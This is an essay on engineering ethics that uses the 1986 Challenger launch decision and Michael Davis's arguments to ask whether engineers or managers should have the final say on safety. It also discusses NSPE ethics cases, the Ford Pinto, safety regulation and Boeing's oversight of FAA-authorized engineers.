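# Engineering judgment and management judgment in safety-critical decisions

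## The Challenger launch decision and the remark about hats

Engineering judgment is a conclusion about how a technical system will behave. Trained people reach it under the standards of their profession, often without a full calculation. For example, an engineer might inspect a bridge after a flood, find gravel missing from around one of the piers, and conclude that the bridge can still carry cars but not trucks. Management judgment is a conclusion about what an organization should do, and it requires weighing cost, schedule, customers and staff along with the technical advice. A bus company manager uses it when deciding to keep the oldest buses running for another year.

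Engineering judgment and management judgment can conflict, and when lives are at risk it matters which prevails. The usual example in writing on engineering ethics is the launch of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people on board died. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket motors, had advised NASA to wait for warmer weather. Thiokol's managers reversed that advice the same night, after one of them told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Ethicists still disagree about who should have decided, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan has offered a different explanation of why the launch went ahead.

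Most of the evidence comes from the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986). President Reagan set up the commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state. Its members included the astronauts Neil Armstrong and Sally Ride and the physicist Richard Feynman. The commission questioned the participants within a month of the accident. NASA did not normally record its teleconferences, so the witnesses relied on memory and on notes some of them made. They largely agree on the order of events but differ on what some of those events meant.

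### The O-rings and the cold

A solid rocket booster is a stack of steel cylinders full of propellant. Where two cylinders meet, a lip on one fits into a slot on the other, and two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, seal the remaining gap. The hot gas reaches the primary ring first, and the designers intended the secondary ring behind it as a backup.

At ignition, gas pressure pushed the primary ring across its groove and squeezed it into the gap. Before each launch, technicians ran a leak test on the joint that pressed the primary ring against the wrong side of its groove, 20 or 30 thousandths of an inch from where it needed to be, but pushed the secondary ring in the right direction.

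The primary ring had to move fast, because the rising pressure also bent the metal parts and opened the gap. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had inspected many of the joints after flight, estimated that the secondary ring had a good chance of sealing during the first 170 thousandths of a second, a lower chance from then until 330 thousandths, and possibly none after that. So the secondary ring would probably hold if the primary failed at once, but it might not if the primary was slow and gas leaked past it for longer. Since December 1982 NASA had listed the seal as "Criticality 1", its class for parts that had no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

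Cold made the primary O-ring slower to seal because it stiffened the rubber and thickened the grease around it. Boisjoly compared sealing a joint with a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Cold rubber also springs back slowly. In a bench test at Thiokol, engineers squeezed a short piece of O-ring between two metal plates and then drew the plates slightly apart. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when they stopped the test after ten minutes.

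The evidence from flights was harder to interpret. Thiokol calculated that the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C) on the coldest launch before Challenger, in January 1985. Boisjoly examined the boosters afterwards and found that hot gas had got past the primary ring in two joints, which the engineers called blow-by. The grease behind the ring was jet black over arcs of 80 and 110 degrees. But a launch at 75°F that October also had blow-by, though the stain was grayer and covered an arc of only about 40 degrees, and ten motors that had flown at temperatures between those two showed none. Thiokol had also run two small-scale tests at 30°F in which no gas got past the ring, but the test rig had a fixed gap and so did not reproduce the way the gap in a real joint opens.

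Boisjoly had already warned his vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, in writing on 31 July 1985 that a failure of the joint would be "a catastrophe of the highest order - loss of human life". Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol set up a task team on the seals within about a week. In August, Arnold Thompson, who supervised the design of the motor cases, recommended in a memo that flights stop until the company could roughly double the squeeze on the rings. He received no formal reply.

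### Who took part

About 30 people joined the main teleconference from Thiokol's plant in Utah, Kennedy Space Center in Florida, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which was responsible for the boosters. These ten appear most in the testimony.

| Person | Post | Background or role |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Lund | Vice president of engineering, Thiokol | Ran engineering for three divisions |
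| Jerald Mason | Senior vice president, Thiokol's Utah operations | Lund's superior |
| Calvin Wiggins | Vice president and general manager, Thiokol's space division | Reported to Mason |
| Joe Kilminster | Vice president for space booster programs, Thiokol | Reported to Wiggins; signed the flight-readiness papers |
| Roger Boisjoly | Senior scientist, Thiokol | Member of the seal task team; five and a half years at the company |
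| Arnold Thompson | Supervisor of structures design, Thiokol | 21 years at the company; led about 25 people |
| Allan McDonald | Director of the solid rocket motor project, Thiokol | Degrees in chemical engineering and engineering administration; at Kennedy that night |
| Lawrence Mulloy | Manager of the booster project, Marshall | At Kennedy that night |
| Stanley Reinartz | Manager of the Shuttle Projects Office, Marshall | Mulloy's superior; at Kennedy that night |
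| George Hardy | Deputy director of science and engineering, Marshall | In Alabama that night |

Of the Thiokol men who testified on 25 February, only McDonald told the commissioners what he had studied, and they did not ask Lund or Mason. Lund's job made him both an engineer and a manager, since he led Thiokol's engineers and spoke for them to NASA but was also a company vice president. He did not formally have the final say. Mason had told the Rogers Commission on 14 February that Lund made technical recommendations to Kilminster, who was free to act on them as he saw fit. The final decision went from Kilminster to Wiggins and, if necessary, to Mason.

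### The evening of 27 January

High crosswinds had stopped a launch attempt at 12:36 p.m. Eastern time that day, and NASA was now aiming for 9:38 the next morning. The forecast was for a very cold night, so a manager at Marshall asked whether Thiokol had any concerns. Engineers met in Utah at about 2:30 and heard that the temperature might fall to 18°F overnight. One of them, Robert Ebeling, telephoned McDonald in Florida. McDonald told him to bring in Lund and work out a launch temperature the company could defend. He said this should be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

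After a first, shorter call, the main teleconference began at about 8:45. The Thiokol engineers had had only a couple of hours to prepare, and most of the charts they faxed were handwritten. Boisjoly argued that cold would delay the seal. When someone asked him to quantify this, he said he could not, but that the change was "away from goodness". Lund then recommended not launching until the O-rings were at least 53°F, the lowest temperature at which any had flown. The forecast for the rings next morning was 29°F (−2°C).

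NASA's managers did not like Thiokol's recommendation against launching. Hardy said he was appalled by it, but that he would not recommend a launch over Thiokol's objection. Mulloy argued that blow-by had also happened in warm weather, so the data did not tie it to temperature, and that NASA's existing grounds for flying still held. He also objected to a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. In several accounts, he asked whether Thiokol wanted to wait until April. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that he may have used some of those words, but he doubted that they had gone out over the teleconference, because he knew of nobody outside Kennedy who had heard them. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer in Utah, had testified that he heard a question of that sort.

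Mulloy asked Kilminster for his recommendation. Kilminster said he could not recommend launching against the advice of his engineers and asked for five minutes off the line. Before the break, McDonald said that cold would slow both O-rings but the primary more, since the leak test left the secondary in the right position to seal. He meant this as a factor to consider, but Hardy took it as support for launching, and even Boisjoly was briefly confused.

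The caucus was meant to last five minutes but took about thirty. In Utah, Mason, Wiggins, Kilminster and Lund sat with roughly ten engineers. By Boisjoly's account, Mason opened by saying that a management decision was necessary. Thompson got up and sketched the joint again for the managers on a pad of paper, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot from the two flights. Each stopped when he felt he was getting nowhere. Mason repeated that they had to make a management decision. Then, by Boisjoly's account, he asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Mason then polled Lund, Kilminster and Wiggins, and all four managers favored launching.

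At Kennedy, McDonald spent the break arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz. They understood that the motors were good for temperatures from 40 to 90°F. Mulloy said this range applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F, so other parts could be colder. McDonald thought this was absurd, because such a large mass of propellant would barely cool during hours of bitter cold, but the O-rings would get cold.

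The call resumed at about 11:00. Kilminster read out the reasons for launching, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing. As the senior Thiokol man at Kennedy, McDonald expected to sign it, but he told Mulloy that he would not. Kilminster signed it in Utah and faxed it at about 11:45.

In the fax, Kilminster acknowledged that the O-rings would be harder and slower to seat, and that more gas might get past the primary ring. But he called the temperature data "not conclusive on predicting primary O-ring blow-by". He also wrote that the primary ring could lose three times as much material to the hot gas as it had on the January 1985 flight and still seal, and that if it did not seal, the secondary ring would. Thiokol recommended that the launch proceed.

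McDonald kept objecting while he waited for the fax. He gave three reasons to cancel: the cold O-rings, the ice on the launch pad, and seas so high that the booster recovery ships were heading for shore. He said that if anything went wrong, he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. Mulloy and Reinartz told him that these were not his problems but that they would pass on his concerns. McDonald later denied press reports that his superior had overruled him. He said he had chosen not to sign because the people in Utah who had the data should make the recommendation. Mulloy remembered nothing odd about Kilminster signing, since Kilminster signed all such papers.

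Around midnight Mulloy and Reinartz spoke by telephone with Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program from Houston. They discussed the ships and the ice, but Mulloy did not mention the O-rings because he thought Thiokol and Marshall had settled that question at their own level. Aldrich, the launch director and the head of space flight at NASA headquarters all testified that they had not known about Thiokol's objections. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 the next morning.

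### Mason's reasons and Boisjoly's account

Mason gave the Rogers Commission two reasons for treating the question as one for managers. The first was that the engineers were not going to agree. Once that was clear, he said, he polled only the management people because everyone had already had a chance to speak. He gave the second reason when the commission's executive director asked what he had meant by the remark about hats. Mason replied that Thiokol lacked the data to calculate how long the primary ring would take to move, so the answer would take "a judgment, rather than a precise engineering calculation".

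Ride asked Mason whether Thiokol had tested the timing of the seal at about 30°F, and he said it had not. General Donald Kutyna asked why they could not have waited a day. Mason said a day would have brought no more information. "You would have gained temperature," Kutyna answered, and Mason agreed. Rogers asked whether Mason's remark to Lund had been pressure on a subordinate to change his mind. Mason said he hoped not, "but it could be interpreted that way".

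Boisjoly and Mason disagreed about the engineers' positions on launching. Boisjoly testified that no engineer said anything in favor of it, before the break or during it. Mason agreed that Boisjoly and Thompson had stayed opposed, but he counted two others as supportive and Russell as neutral. He based this on knowing the men and their manner. When Rogers asked whether any of them had actually said they had changed their minds, Mason answered, "Not per se, no." Russell's testimony doesn't fully match either account. He still favored the 53°F limit, and he remembered wondering whether he would have the courage to say no if Mason asked him. But he also said he had seen an increased risk but not a danger. Boisjoly acknowledged that some colleagues had since said they would support the decision.

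They also differed over what the caucus had learned. Mason emphasized old tests in which engineers had cut pieces out of O-rings and found that the rings still sealed with 125 thousandths of an inch missing. The threefold margin in the fax came from these tests. Kilminster conceded that this was the only new item in the discussion and that the company had had the data all along. Boisjoly accepted that the rings had enough margin against erosion but thought this was irrelevant, because the danger was that a cold ring would take longer to seal and the gas would keep eroding it in the meantime.

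Mason called the pressure from NASA normal. He said that nobody in the caucus had discussed the schedule and that McDonald's comment about the secondary ring had prompted the caucus more than NASA's displeasure had. Boisjoly believed that the managers were under a lot of pressure to launch. The Rogers Commission's view was closer to Boisjoly's. It concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer".

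Boisjoly told the commission that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer's input and then decide. He had given his view, but he thought the decision was wrong and left the room "feeling badly defeated".

### Lund and the burden of proof

Rogers asked Lund how he came to change his mind when he changed his hat. Lund answered that for years Thiokol had gone before Marshall to show that its motors were ready to fly. That evening the roles "kind of switched", and he and his colleagues were trying to prove that the motor would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. He noticed the switch only some days later.

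Lund was describing a reversal of the burden of proof, in which those who objected to a launch had to show that it was unsafe, instead of those who wanted to go ahead having to show that it was safe. McDonald, Boisjoly and Russell each testified to the same reversal. At many earlier reviews, people at Marshall had questioned McDonald about very minor defects, and he had always had to show why the part was still fit to fly. Kilminster did not share this impression and said NASA had only asked Thiokol to look at the data again.

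Lund also had technical reasons. Motors that flew only a few degrees warmer than 53°F had come back clean, so he was not convinced that temperature was the cause. But he agreed that he would have held to his first recommendation at 9 or 10°F. Commissioner David Acheson replied that temperature plainly mattered, then, and only the margin was in doubt, and Lund accepted this.

A second no from Lund would have stopped the launch, but Lund said he could not tell what NASA would do, since it had not accepted his first no. Mason, by contrast, said he had fully realized that he and his colleagues were in effect making the decision to launch. When Commissioner Joseph Sutter asked why Lund had not simply told NASA that the decision was Thiokol's, Lund said that with hindsight this was "probably what I should have done".

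Feynman suggested to Boisjoly that the engineers could never have met the demand to prove that the seals would fail in the cold. The shuttle had six such joints, and five of them held the next morning, so a prediction that the seals would fail would have been wrong about most of them. Feynman suggested that the engineers could instead offer a judgment that the probability of failure had risen too far, and Boisjoly agreed.

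## The case for giving engineers the last word on safety

Michael Davis, a philosopher at the Illinois Institute of Technology, argued in a 1991 article that Lund should have made his decision as an engineer. Davis expanded the argument in *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1998).

Davis considered what Mason wanted from Lund and concluded that thinking like an engineer must involve more than technical knowledge. If the difference were only that managers handle people and engineers handle things, Mason would have been telling Lund to use his technical knowledge only to understand his engineers, as he might use a foreign language. Davis found this implausible because Mason had just gone over the technical evidence himself. Davis turned to engineers' codes of ethics for the rest of what that thinking involves. The codes of his time required engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health and welfare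 of the public".

Holding safety paramount means putting it above an engineer's duties to an employer or client. The code that the American Institute of Electrical Engineers adopted in 1912 instead made protecting the client's or employer's interests an engineer's "first professional obligation", and its duties to the public were mostly about helping people understand engineering correctly. Engineers must still serve their employers as "faithful agents or trustees", but safety now comes first if the two duties conflict.

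This is stricter than ordinary morality. As Davis pointed out, nobody blames a parent for driving a child to school instead of using the bus, although the extra car slightly raises the chance that someone will die on the road. People are usually allowed to give some extra weight to the interests of those close to them. Davis had to explain why an engineer may not do the same for a company when its future and its employees' jobs depend on a launch.

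### A convention among engineers

Davis rejected two simple explanations of why engineers should follow their profession's code. The first is that they promised to. Lund may never have made such a promise, and perhaps half of American engineers never join a society that has a code, but we would not excuse any of them for ignoring safety. The second is that society demands it. But no law binds all engineers to the code, and most people know too little about engineering ethics to have a view. Law and public opinion can also be wrong, as they were about slavery.

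His own explanation was that a code is a convention among engineers, who each gain when the others keep it. He imagined engineering without one. Most days would be the same, but now and then an employer would ask for something legal and profitable that put people in danger, and an engineer could object only as a private person. The employer could then find another engineer who did not mind. It could also reasonably treat the first engineer's scruples as a disability, "much like a tendency to make errors", so engineers would have to choose between their consciences and their careers.

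If engineers generally follow their professional code, raising safety objections is part of the job. An employer who replaces an engineer who objects can expect the same objection from the replacement.

Davis noted that the problem is a prisoner's dilemma, in which people who each follow their own interest all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two engineers can each do a dangerous piece of work, and both would prefer that nobody did it. If one refuses, the other can take the work, and the first has lost a job without making anyone safer. So each has a reason to say yes, and the work goes ahead. A convention that both will refuse solves the problem if each can rely on the other to follow it.

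This gives Lund a reason to want other engineers to keep the code, but he might still do better by breaking it himself. Davis answered this with a principle of ordinary morality, which he summed up as "Don't cheat". Someone who voluntarily takes the benefits of a cooperative practice owes it to the other participants to follow the rules that make those benefits possible. People take the benefits of engineering when they claim to be engineers, for example by earning a degree or accepting a job that calls for an engineer, even if they sign nothing. Davis compared the obligation to a legal quasi-contract, which rests on what it is fair to ask of someone who has benefited.

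The philosopher Robert Nozick had attacked this principle of fairness in 1974, and many philosophers thought his criticism devastating. Davis replied that most such attacks concern benefits that people receive without asking for them. For example, people who plant flowers along a street cannot bill the neighbors for the view. But people choose to become engineers, and those who dislike the duties can choose other work. Davis admitted he had not shown that every engineer gains overall, and he called it an empirical question whether a given profession is worth the trouble. He took people's decision to become engineers as good evidence that they think it is.

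To justify making an exception and approving the launch, Lund would have had to appeal to Thiokol's interests or his own. But if engineers could set safety aside whenever their employer had a lot to lose, the code would be useless, because that is when employers press them to do so. Lund could not want other engineers to have this excuse, and he had no principle that would allow it only for him. In Davis's view, he let down the engineers who had built up the practice of saying no.

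This is a good argument against putting the customer first, but it is less clear that it fits Lund. In the next chapter, Davis argued that self-interest favored refusing. Lund would at worst have lost his post by refusing, whereas he risked his career by approving the launch against the best technical advice he could get. Lund also had technical doubts about whether the cold had caused the blow-by, and engineers can let one another change their minds about evidence without destroying the code. Davis therefore has to rely on the burden of proof. He wrote that Lund should have delayed the launch because the engineers could not say it would be safe. On that view, even an engineer who is only unsure must refuse.

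Davis accepted that many things had gone wrong before the decision reached Lund, including the joint design, the budget and the way Thiokol and NASA made decisions. He thought these explained why Lund had become the last barrier to disaster but did not excuse him. In *Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces*, Davis (2010) rejected the general form of this excuse, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. He argued that engineers can take responsibility for a technology however many people contribute to it, and that their responsibility is largely what they have taken on as a profession. It follows that people in an occupation with no such convention owe only what law and ordinary morality require, even if their work is just as dangerous.

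### Who counts as the public

An engineer's duty is to the safety of the public, but it was not obvious that the astronauts counted as part of the public because, unlike the people who watched launches from the beach, they worked for Thiokol's client. A 1954 code required professional engineers to guard against any danger to "life, limb or property" in work for which they were responsible, which would plainly have covered the crew. That rule was gone by the time Davis wrote. He suggested that the drafters might have thought it redundant, or too much to ask engineers to protect a client's employees as well as the public.

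Davis proposed reading the word as rational engineers would have meant it. We read other documents this way. "Bachelor" means an unmarried man in a marriage law, but anyone receiving a bachelor's degree in the instructions for a graduation ceremony. Engineers want a rule that saves them from doing work they think is wrong but still lets them practice engineering.

Davis concluded that the "public" must be the people who are vulnerable to an engineer's work because they lack the information, technical knowledge or time to protect themselves. If the word meant everyone, only a danger that threatened everybody about equally would count, and an engineer could ignore a hazard that affected only children or people with bad lungs. If it meant anyone at all, engineers could never put a single person at risk, and there would be no airplanes, mountain tunnels or chemical plants.

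By this definition, the same person can belong to the public for one danger and not for another. The Challenger crew were part of the public for the threat to the O-rings, because they did not know about it and so could not call off the launch over it. But they were not part of the public for the ice on the boosters, since Davis wrote that they had full information about it and could have called off the launch if they found the risk too high.

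Davis considered one more reading, which leaves out employees because they are paid for the risks of their work. He replied that workers can demand pay for a risk only if they know about it. A worker who does not know is as helpless as any outsider, and might be an engineer or someone an engineer loves, so rational engineers would want the rule to protect such workers too. Workers who know the risk and can avoid it have consented to it and no longer need this protection. They must be able to avoid the risk as well as know about it, because otherwise an employer could escape the duty by announcing a danger to workers who could not avoid it.

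Davis therefore concluded that Lund had to either refuse to authorize the launch or insist that someone brief the astronauts and let them decide. A briefing would have made them informed participants rather than members of the public. Either course would have kept Lund from weighing the interests of Thiokol and NASA against the lives of people who did not know they were in danger.

Engineers have the last word on a risk to life only on behalf of people who cannot judge the danger for themselves, and they lose it once those people can judge and choose. The night before Challenger was launched, refusing to approve the launch would have been much easier than arranging to brief the crew, because the crew would have had to hear about the O-rings through NASA. Even the shuttle program's manager in Houston did not know that Thiokol had objected.

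### When managers overrule an engineer

An engineer can have a duty to refuse without having the authority to stop a launch. Davis wrote as if Lund had both, because in his account Kilminster would sign only if Lund approved. But Mason testified that Lund only made recommendations. If so, Thiokol's managers could have gone ahead without him, although they might have found that hard to do in front of NASA. An engineer who refuses therefore needs to know what to do if the managers proceed anyway.

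The 2019 code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) requires engineers whose judgment is "overruled under circumstances that endanger life or property" to notify their employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". They may not sign plans that fall short of engineering standards. If the employer insists, they must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project. Under these rules, managers can still overrule engineers, and the engineer's power lies in refusing to sign and taking the matter to someone outside.

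The society's Board of Ethical Review answers members' questions, and its opinions show how much it expects an engineer to do about a safety problem. In NSPE Case 00-5, a local government engineer closed a 280-foot bridge because many of its wooden piles had rotted. Residents faced a ten-mile detour, and about 200 people signed a petition to reopen the bridge, but the county commission refused. A public works director then had a retired inspector look at the bridge. Neither of them was an engineer. Workers added two supporting piles, and the bridge reopened with a five-ton limit. Log trucks and tankers were soon crossing it regularly, while school buses still took the detour.

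The board decided that the engineer should have pressed his supervisor at once to enforce the limit and, if that failed, gone to county, state and federal officials and the state licensing board. He should also have checked whether the two new piles made the bridge safe for five tons. Giving in to public pressure or an employer when he believed there was great danger would be "an abrogation of the engineer's most fundamental responsibility".

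The board has applied the same standard to danger during construction. In Case 84-5, as NSPE recounts it, an engineer told a client that a project was dangerous enough to need a full-time on-site representative. The client said this would cost too much, and the engineer continued without complaint. The board ruled that he should have insisted on the representative or refused to continue. It acknowledged that this might seem harsh but thought no other approach was consistent with the code.

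An engineer's duty is much more limited when nobody is in danger. NSPE also considered an engineer at a computer chip plant whose staff were finding about one defective chip in 150. His supervisor told them to let more chips through and handle complaints under the company's warranty. The board said the engineer should make sure that higher management heard his concerns, but that he had then done his duty, whatever management decided. This fits Davis's argument that engineers have a special claim over safety but not over everything technical.

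In Case 82-5, an engineer at a large defense company reported excessive costs and delays by subcontractors, and his employer rejected the reports. According to NSPE's *Duty of Government Engineer*, the board found that he had a right to take the matter further but no duty to do so. The board called the decision a matter of "personal conscience" and warned that whistleblowers may lose their jobs.

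Engineers can lose their jobs over safety too. In an earlier case, the board held that engineers who believed a product was unsafe were justified in refusing to work on it, but NSPE records that it also expected that they would probably lose their jobs. This is a problem for Davis, who argues that compliance is fair because engineers benefit from being able to object without sacrificing their careers. In another chapter he doubted that much could be done to protect whistleblowers. A professional objection may carry more weight than a private one, but the engineer can still be fired for making it. Engineers therefore gain less from the convention than his thought experiment suggests, and fairness requires less of them in return.

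The overruled-engineer rule would have placed obligations on Boisjoly and Thompson as well as Lund. Boisjoly and Thompson stayed silent when the call resumed, so NASA did not learn that they were still opposed. McDonald, who kept objecting, came closer to what the rule requires.

### An engineer hired as a manager

Lund was a company vice president, and companies hire vice presidents to do more than give technical opinions. He could have answered Davis that his job was now to manage, and that his engineering degree could not oblige him to manage badly.

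Davis agreed that Lund could wear a management hat, but only in addition to his engineering one. Lund's job as vice president for engineering was to represent engineering judgment when managers made decisions. When he took off his engineering hat, he became one more manager in a room that already had others, and he stopped doing the work Thiokol needed him for. So he acted wrongly even from management's point of view.

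Davis did not think Lund was wicked or careless. Promotion and training had taught him to see things as a manager does, and in most companies engineers make recommendations to managers, who then decide. Nobody at Thiokol seems to have made it clear that his post was different. Davis suggested that if the company's headquarters had regularly told Lund it counted on him to stand up for engineering, Mason could hardly have made the remark about hats in front of so many people, and could instead have told NASA that his hands were tied.

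This reply covers Lund because of the post he held, whereas the argument from fairness applies to anyone who claims to be an engineer. That could include Mason, who ran Thiokol's Utah operations and whom Davis also described as an engineer. If Mason still claimed to be one, fairness bound him as much as Lund. NSPE takes the broader view in a note to its code, where it points out that companies act through real people and that engineers must follow the code whatever form the business takes.

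Neither reason applies to a manager who has never been an engineer. NSPE's board considered a case in which managers at a company that built facilities for coal mines were changing an engineer's structural designs without telling him. None of the managers had an engineering degree or could do the calculations, although one had 35 years of experience in the field. The engineer had no authority over them, and they had no duties as engineers that the board could appeal to. The board told him to press his concerns inside the company and then, if necessary, go to public officials.

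A company could therefore avoid a conflict like Lund's by giving such posts to people who are not engineers. But Davis argued in "Engineers and Business Managers: The Odd Couple" (2019), reprinted in his *Engineering as a Global Profession* (2021), that companies hire engineers partly for their commitment to safety. An engineer in charge of safety tests will run them to engineering standards even when the results hurt the employer in the short term. A company may want this for its own sake, because the law requires an engineer, or because its lawyers fear the cost of an accident. In Davis's view, managers have no comparable commitment because management is not a profession. It has no moral ideal of its own, and managers owe their main loyalty to their employer.

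An employer who hires engineers for this commitment has little reason to complain when they act on it. But this does not establish which decisions engineers should make. Davis thought that neither the engineer's nor the manager's way of thinking was better in general. He called it nearly a tautology that each is better for its own kind of decision. The textbook writers Harris, Pritchard and Rabins proposed a test for telling the two kinds of decision apart.

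### Whether engineers keep the convention

Davis accepted that fairness requires people to do their share only if others are doing theirs. If engineers did not generally act as the code requires, he wrote, it would be "a dead letter, not a living practice". Lund would then have had no professional reason to follow it and would have had to rely on his private judgment.

Davis's evidence that engineers followed the practice came from the same evening. Thiokol's engineers had recommended against the launch because they put the astronauts' safety first, as their code requires. He did not suppose they had read it. He observed that many engineers know they have a code but have never seen it, whereas lawyers can usually find a copy of theirs in the office. He thought that engineers nonetheless treat safety differently from how managers do, as if the code were "hard-wired" into them. In his later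 paper, he traced this partly to engineering courses, where students learn standards for safety, reliability and accuracy as part of good technical work.

One meeting is weak evidence of how engineers generally behave, and it does not show that the engineers there were following a professional convention. Boisjoly had warned of the loss of human life, and anyone who expected seven people to die would object, with or without a code. A better test would be a case where engineers refuse a risk that ordinary morality allows. When Davis interviewed engineers and managers at ten companies, nobody cited a professional code as a guide. People can follow a convention without knowing its text, so this does not refute him, but it makes the convention hard to distinguish from ordinary decency and good training.

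The convention is supposed to make employers and clients treat an engineer's no as a professional judgment. On the evening before the Challenger launch, NASA at first did so, and Hardy would not recommend launching over Thiokol's objection. The convention held up the launch for an hour or two, but it did not stop Thiokol's own determined managers from overruling their engineers.

Engineers might have the same duty for a reason that does not depend on what other engineers do. *Ethics & Professional Responsibility*, a textbook chapter that opens with Davis's account of the launch, emphasizes trust. People crossing a bridge cannot check the structure and must rely on those who designed and inspected it. Society lets professions largely regulate themselves, and in return expects them to use their expertise for the public good. By this standard, Lund failed because he let the company's needs control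 his judgment.

Davis rejected the idea that professions have codes because of a bargain with society. He thought such a bargain could not explain why engineers argue over the details of their codes, or why the early codes said so much about how engineers should treat one another. But these objections only concern why professions have codes. The crew depended on Thiokol's engineers whether or not other engineers were keeping their promises, and that dependence gave Lund a reason to protect its members. Dependence is a safer basis for the duty than the convention, but it applies equally to a manager who knows about a danger, so it is weaker support for giving engineers in particular the last word.

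### Agreement instead of a veto

Davis did not firmly commit to a technical veto, the authority to stop an action as unsafe with no manager able to overrule the decision. In a note to his chapter on Lund, he said he was only assuming that a well-run company would give engineers the last word on some decisions and managers the last word on others. If the two kinds of decision overlapped too much for that, engineers and managers would have to reach a consensus.

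He leaned further toward consensus in "The Odd Couple". He wrote that managers who think mainly about money are sometimes right, because a safety improvement can cost more than a company can afford and go beyond what morality requires. His example was the sealed-beam headlight, which General Electric engineers had shown was technically feasible by 1937. The company was already making money from its existing lamps. Some people there argued that Americans in the Depression should not have to buy expensive new headlights, and that the company could lose a lot of money.

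Val Roper, who led the research team, answered that waiting meant tolerating a horribly high rate of accidents at night. He could not overrule anyone. He worked with other engineers at General Electric, car companies, headlight manufacturers and state regulators on a plan that dealt with the financial worries and kept safety central. The headlight became the industry standard in 1939. Davis pointed out that the headlight would have saved few lives if it had quickly bankrupted the company. He wanted business schools to teach students to manage "with" professionals, and to practice reaching agreements that satisfied both sides.

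Roper had about two years to persuade people, with no single moment when somebody had to say yes or no. Thiokol's managers had to answer that night, with NASA waiting. A company needs a rule about whose judgment prevails when engineers and managers cannot agree in the time they have. If the people exposed to a danger do not know about it, Davis's argument supports a rule that the company does not proceed.

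## The case for letting managers decide on engineers' advice

The main rival to Davis's view is that engineers should report what they know about a danger as plainly as they can, and a manager should then decide whether to go ahead. Even Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission that he accepted this as a general rule. Van de Poel and Royakkers (2011), in *The Responsibilities of Engineers*, treat his remark as an example of separatism, the idea that engineers supply the technical input while managers and politicians decide about values.

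Someone who thinks managers should decide can still condemn the Challenger launch, because managers can have the right to decide and still decide badly. *Towards a Social Ethics of Technology* suggests that many of the popular cases in engineering ethics may be cases of poor project management. If so, the remedy could be to improve management without giving engineers the power to decide.

### Staff and line

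Many organizations divide their employees into staff, who advise, and line managers, who decide. Davis traced this division in American business to the railroads of the mid-nineteenth century, which copied it from the US Army. In the pure form of this model, engineers are staff. They know how to design, check or evaluate something, and they report to a manager, but nobody reports to them except perhaps a few assistants. Line managers command the people below them and answer to the people above. Davis started from this model when he studied ten companies, but he found that real companies did not fit it so neatly.

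Mason's account of Thiokol, in which Lund only made recommendations, fits the model fairly well. On this view, Lund's duty was to give Kilminster an honest recommendation, and Kilminster and his superiors were responsible for what they did with it.

### De George and the Ford Pinto

The Ford Pinto was a small car whose fuel tank could rupture when another vehicle hit it from behind at less than 20 mph. According to Schlossberger's *The Right to an Unsafe Car?* (2013), Ford made two million of them from 1971 through 1976, and the possible fixes would have cost between $1.80 and $15.30 a car. Writers disagree about how many people burned to death because of the design. Schlossberger used a figure of 900, which others consider too high, and calculated that even at that figure, fewer than one Pinto in 2,000 would have been involved in a death. The design met the legal requirements of the time.

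The business ethicist Richard De George used the Pinto case in a 1981 article to ask what engineers in a large company owe the public. He argued that they must do their own work well and report dangers to management, but are not obliged to insist that management adopt their standard of safety.

De George also gave a rule of thumb for going public, which Lee reproduces in *DeGeorge's Conditions*. Engineers may go public if the product will do serious and considerable harm, they have told their superiors, and they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors. They are obliged to go public only if they also have documents that would convince "a reasonable, impartial observer" and strong evidence that publicity would prevent the harm.

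These conditions suit a car that stays on sale for years better than a launch the next morning. Boisjoly had no time to reach Thiokol's board, and he could not quantify the danger. Under De George's rule, he had no duty to call a newspaper that night and no clear permission to do so. But the rule would have allowed him to tell NASA, when the call resumed, that he still disagreed.

De George's argument limits what we can blame engineers for, but it does not by itself show that managers are entitled to reject a warning. Even if an engineer has no duty to insist on an $11 shield, the manager might still have a duty to fit it. The case for letting managers decide therefore requires reasons to think they are the right people to do so.

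### Florman and the law

Samuel Florman, an engineer who wrote several books defending his profession, argued that the law should set levels of safety, rather than individual engineers' consciences. Consciences differ, so if each engineer had the last word, the safety of a car could depend on who happened to be working on its fuel tank. A law also keeps competitors from undercutting a careful company, because they too have to pay for safety features such as a fuel tank shield.

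Coeckelbergh (2006), in *Regulation or Responsibility?*, lists other advantages of regulation: it sets a minimum standard that everyone must meet, lets the public know what to expect and preserves the lessons of earlier designs. But he points out that the future may not resemble the past, and that engineers who are told exactly what to do may treat safety as paperwork and stop thinking about the danger.

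British regulators have tried to avoid this problem by setting goals. After the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, they required offshore companies to make a case that their risks were "as low as reasonably practicable". The companies can choose their own methods but have to justify them. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead, as Thiokol's engineers thought it should. It also means the regulator depends on engineers inside the company to identify the dangers and describe them honestly.

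Managers can interfere with engineers' safety work. Some Boeing employees check safety on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. According to HeraldNet's *Boeing pressured FAA-authorized engineers on safety issues* (2019), before 2004 the FAA appointed these employees and they reported to its technical staff. Under the later system, Boeing managers appointed them and they reported to those managers. One employee who had worked on the 737 Max said of requests for tests, "If it costs the company time and money, they'd pound on you".

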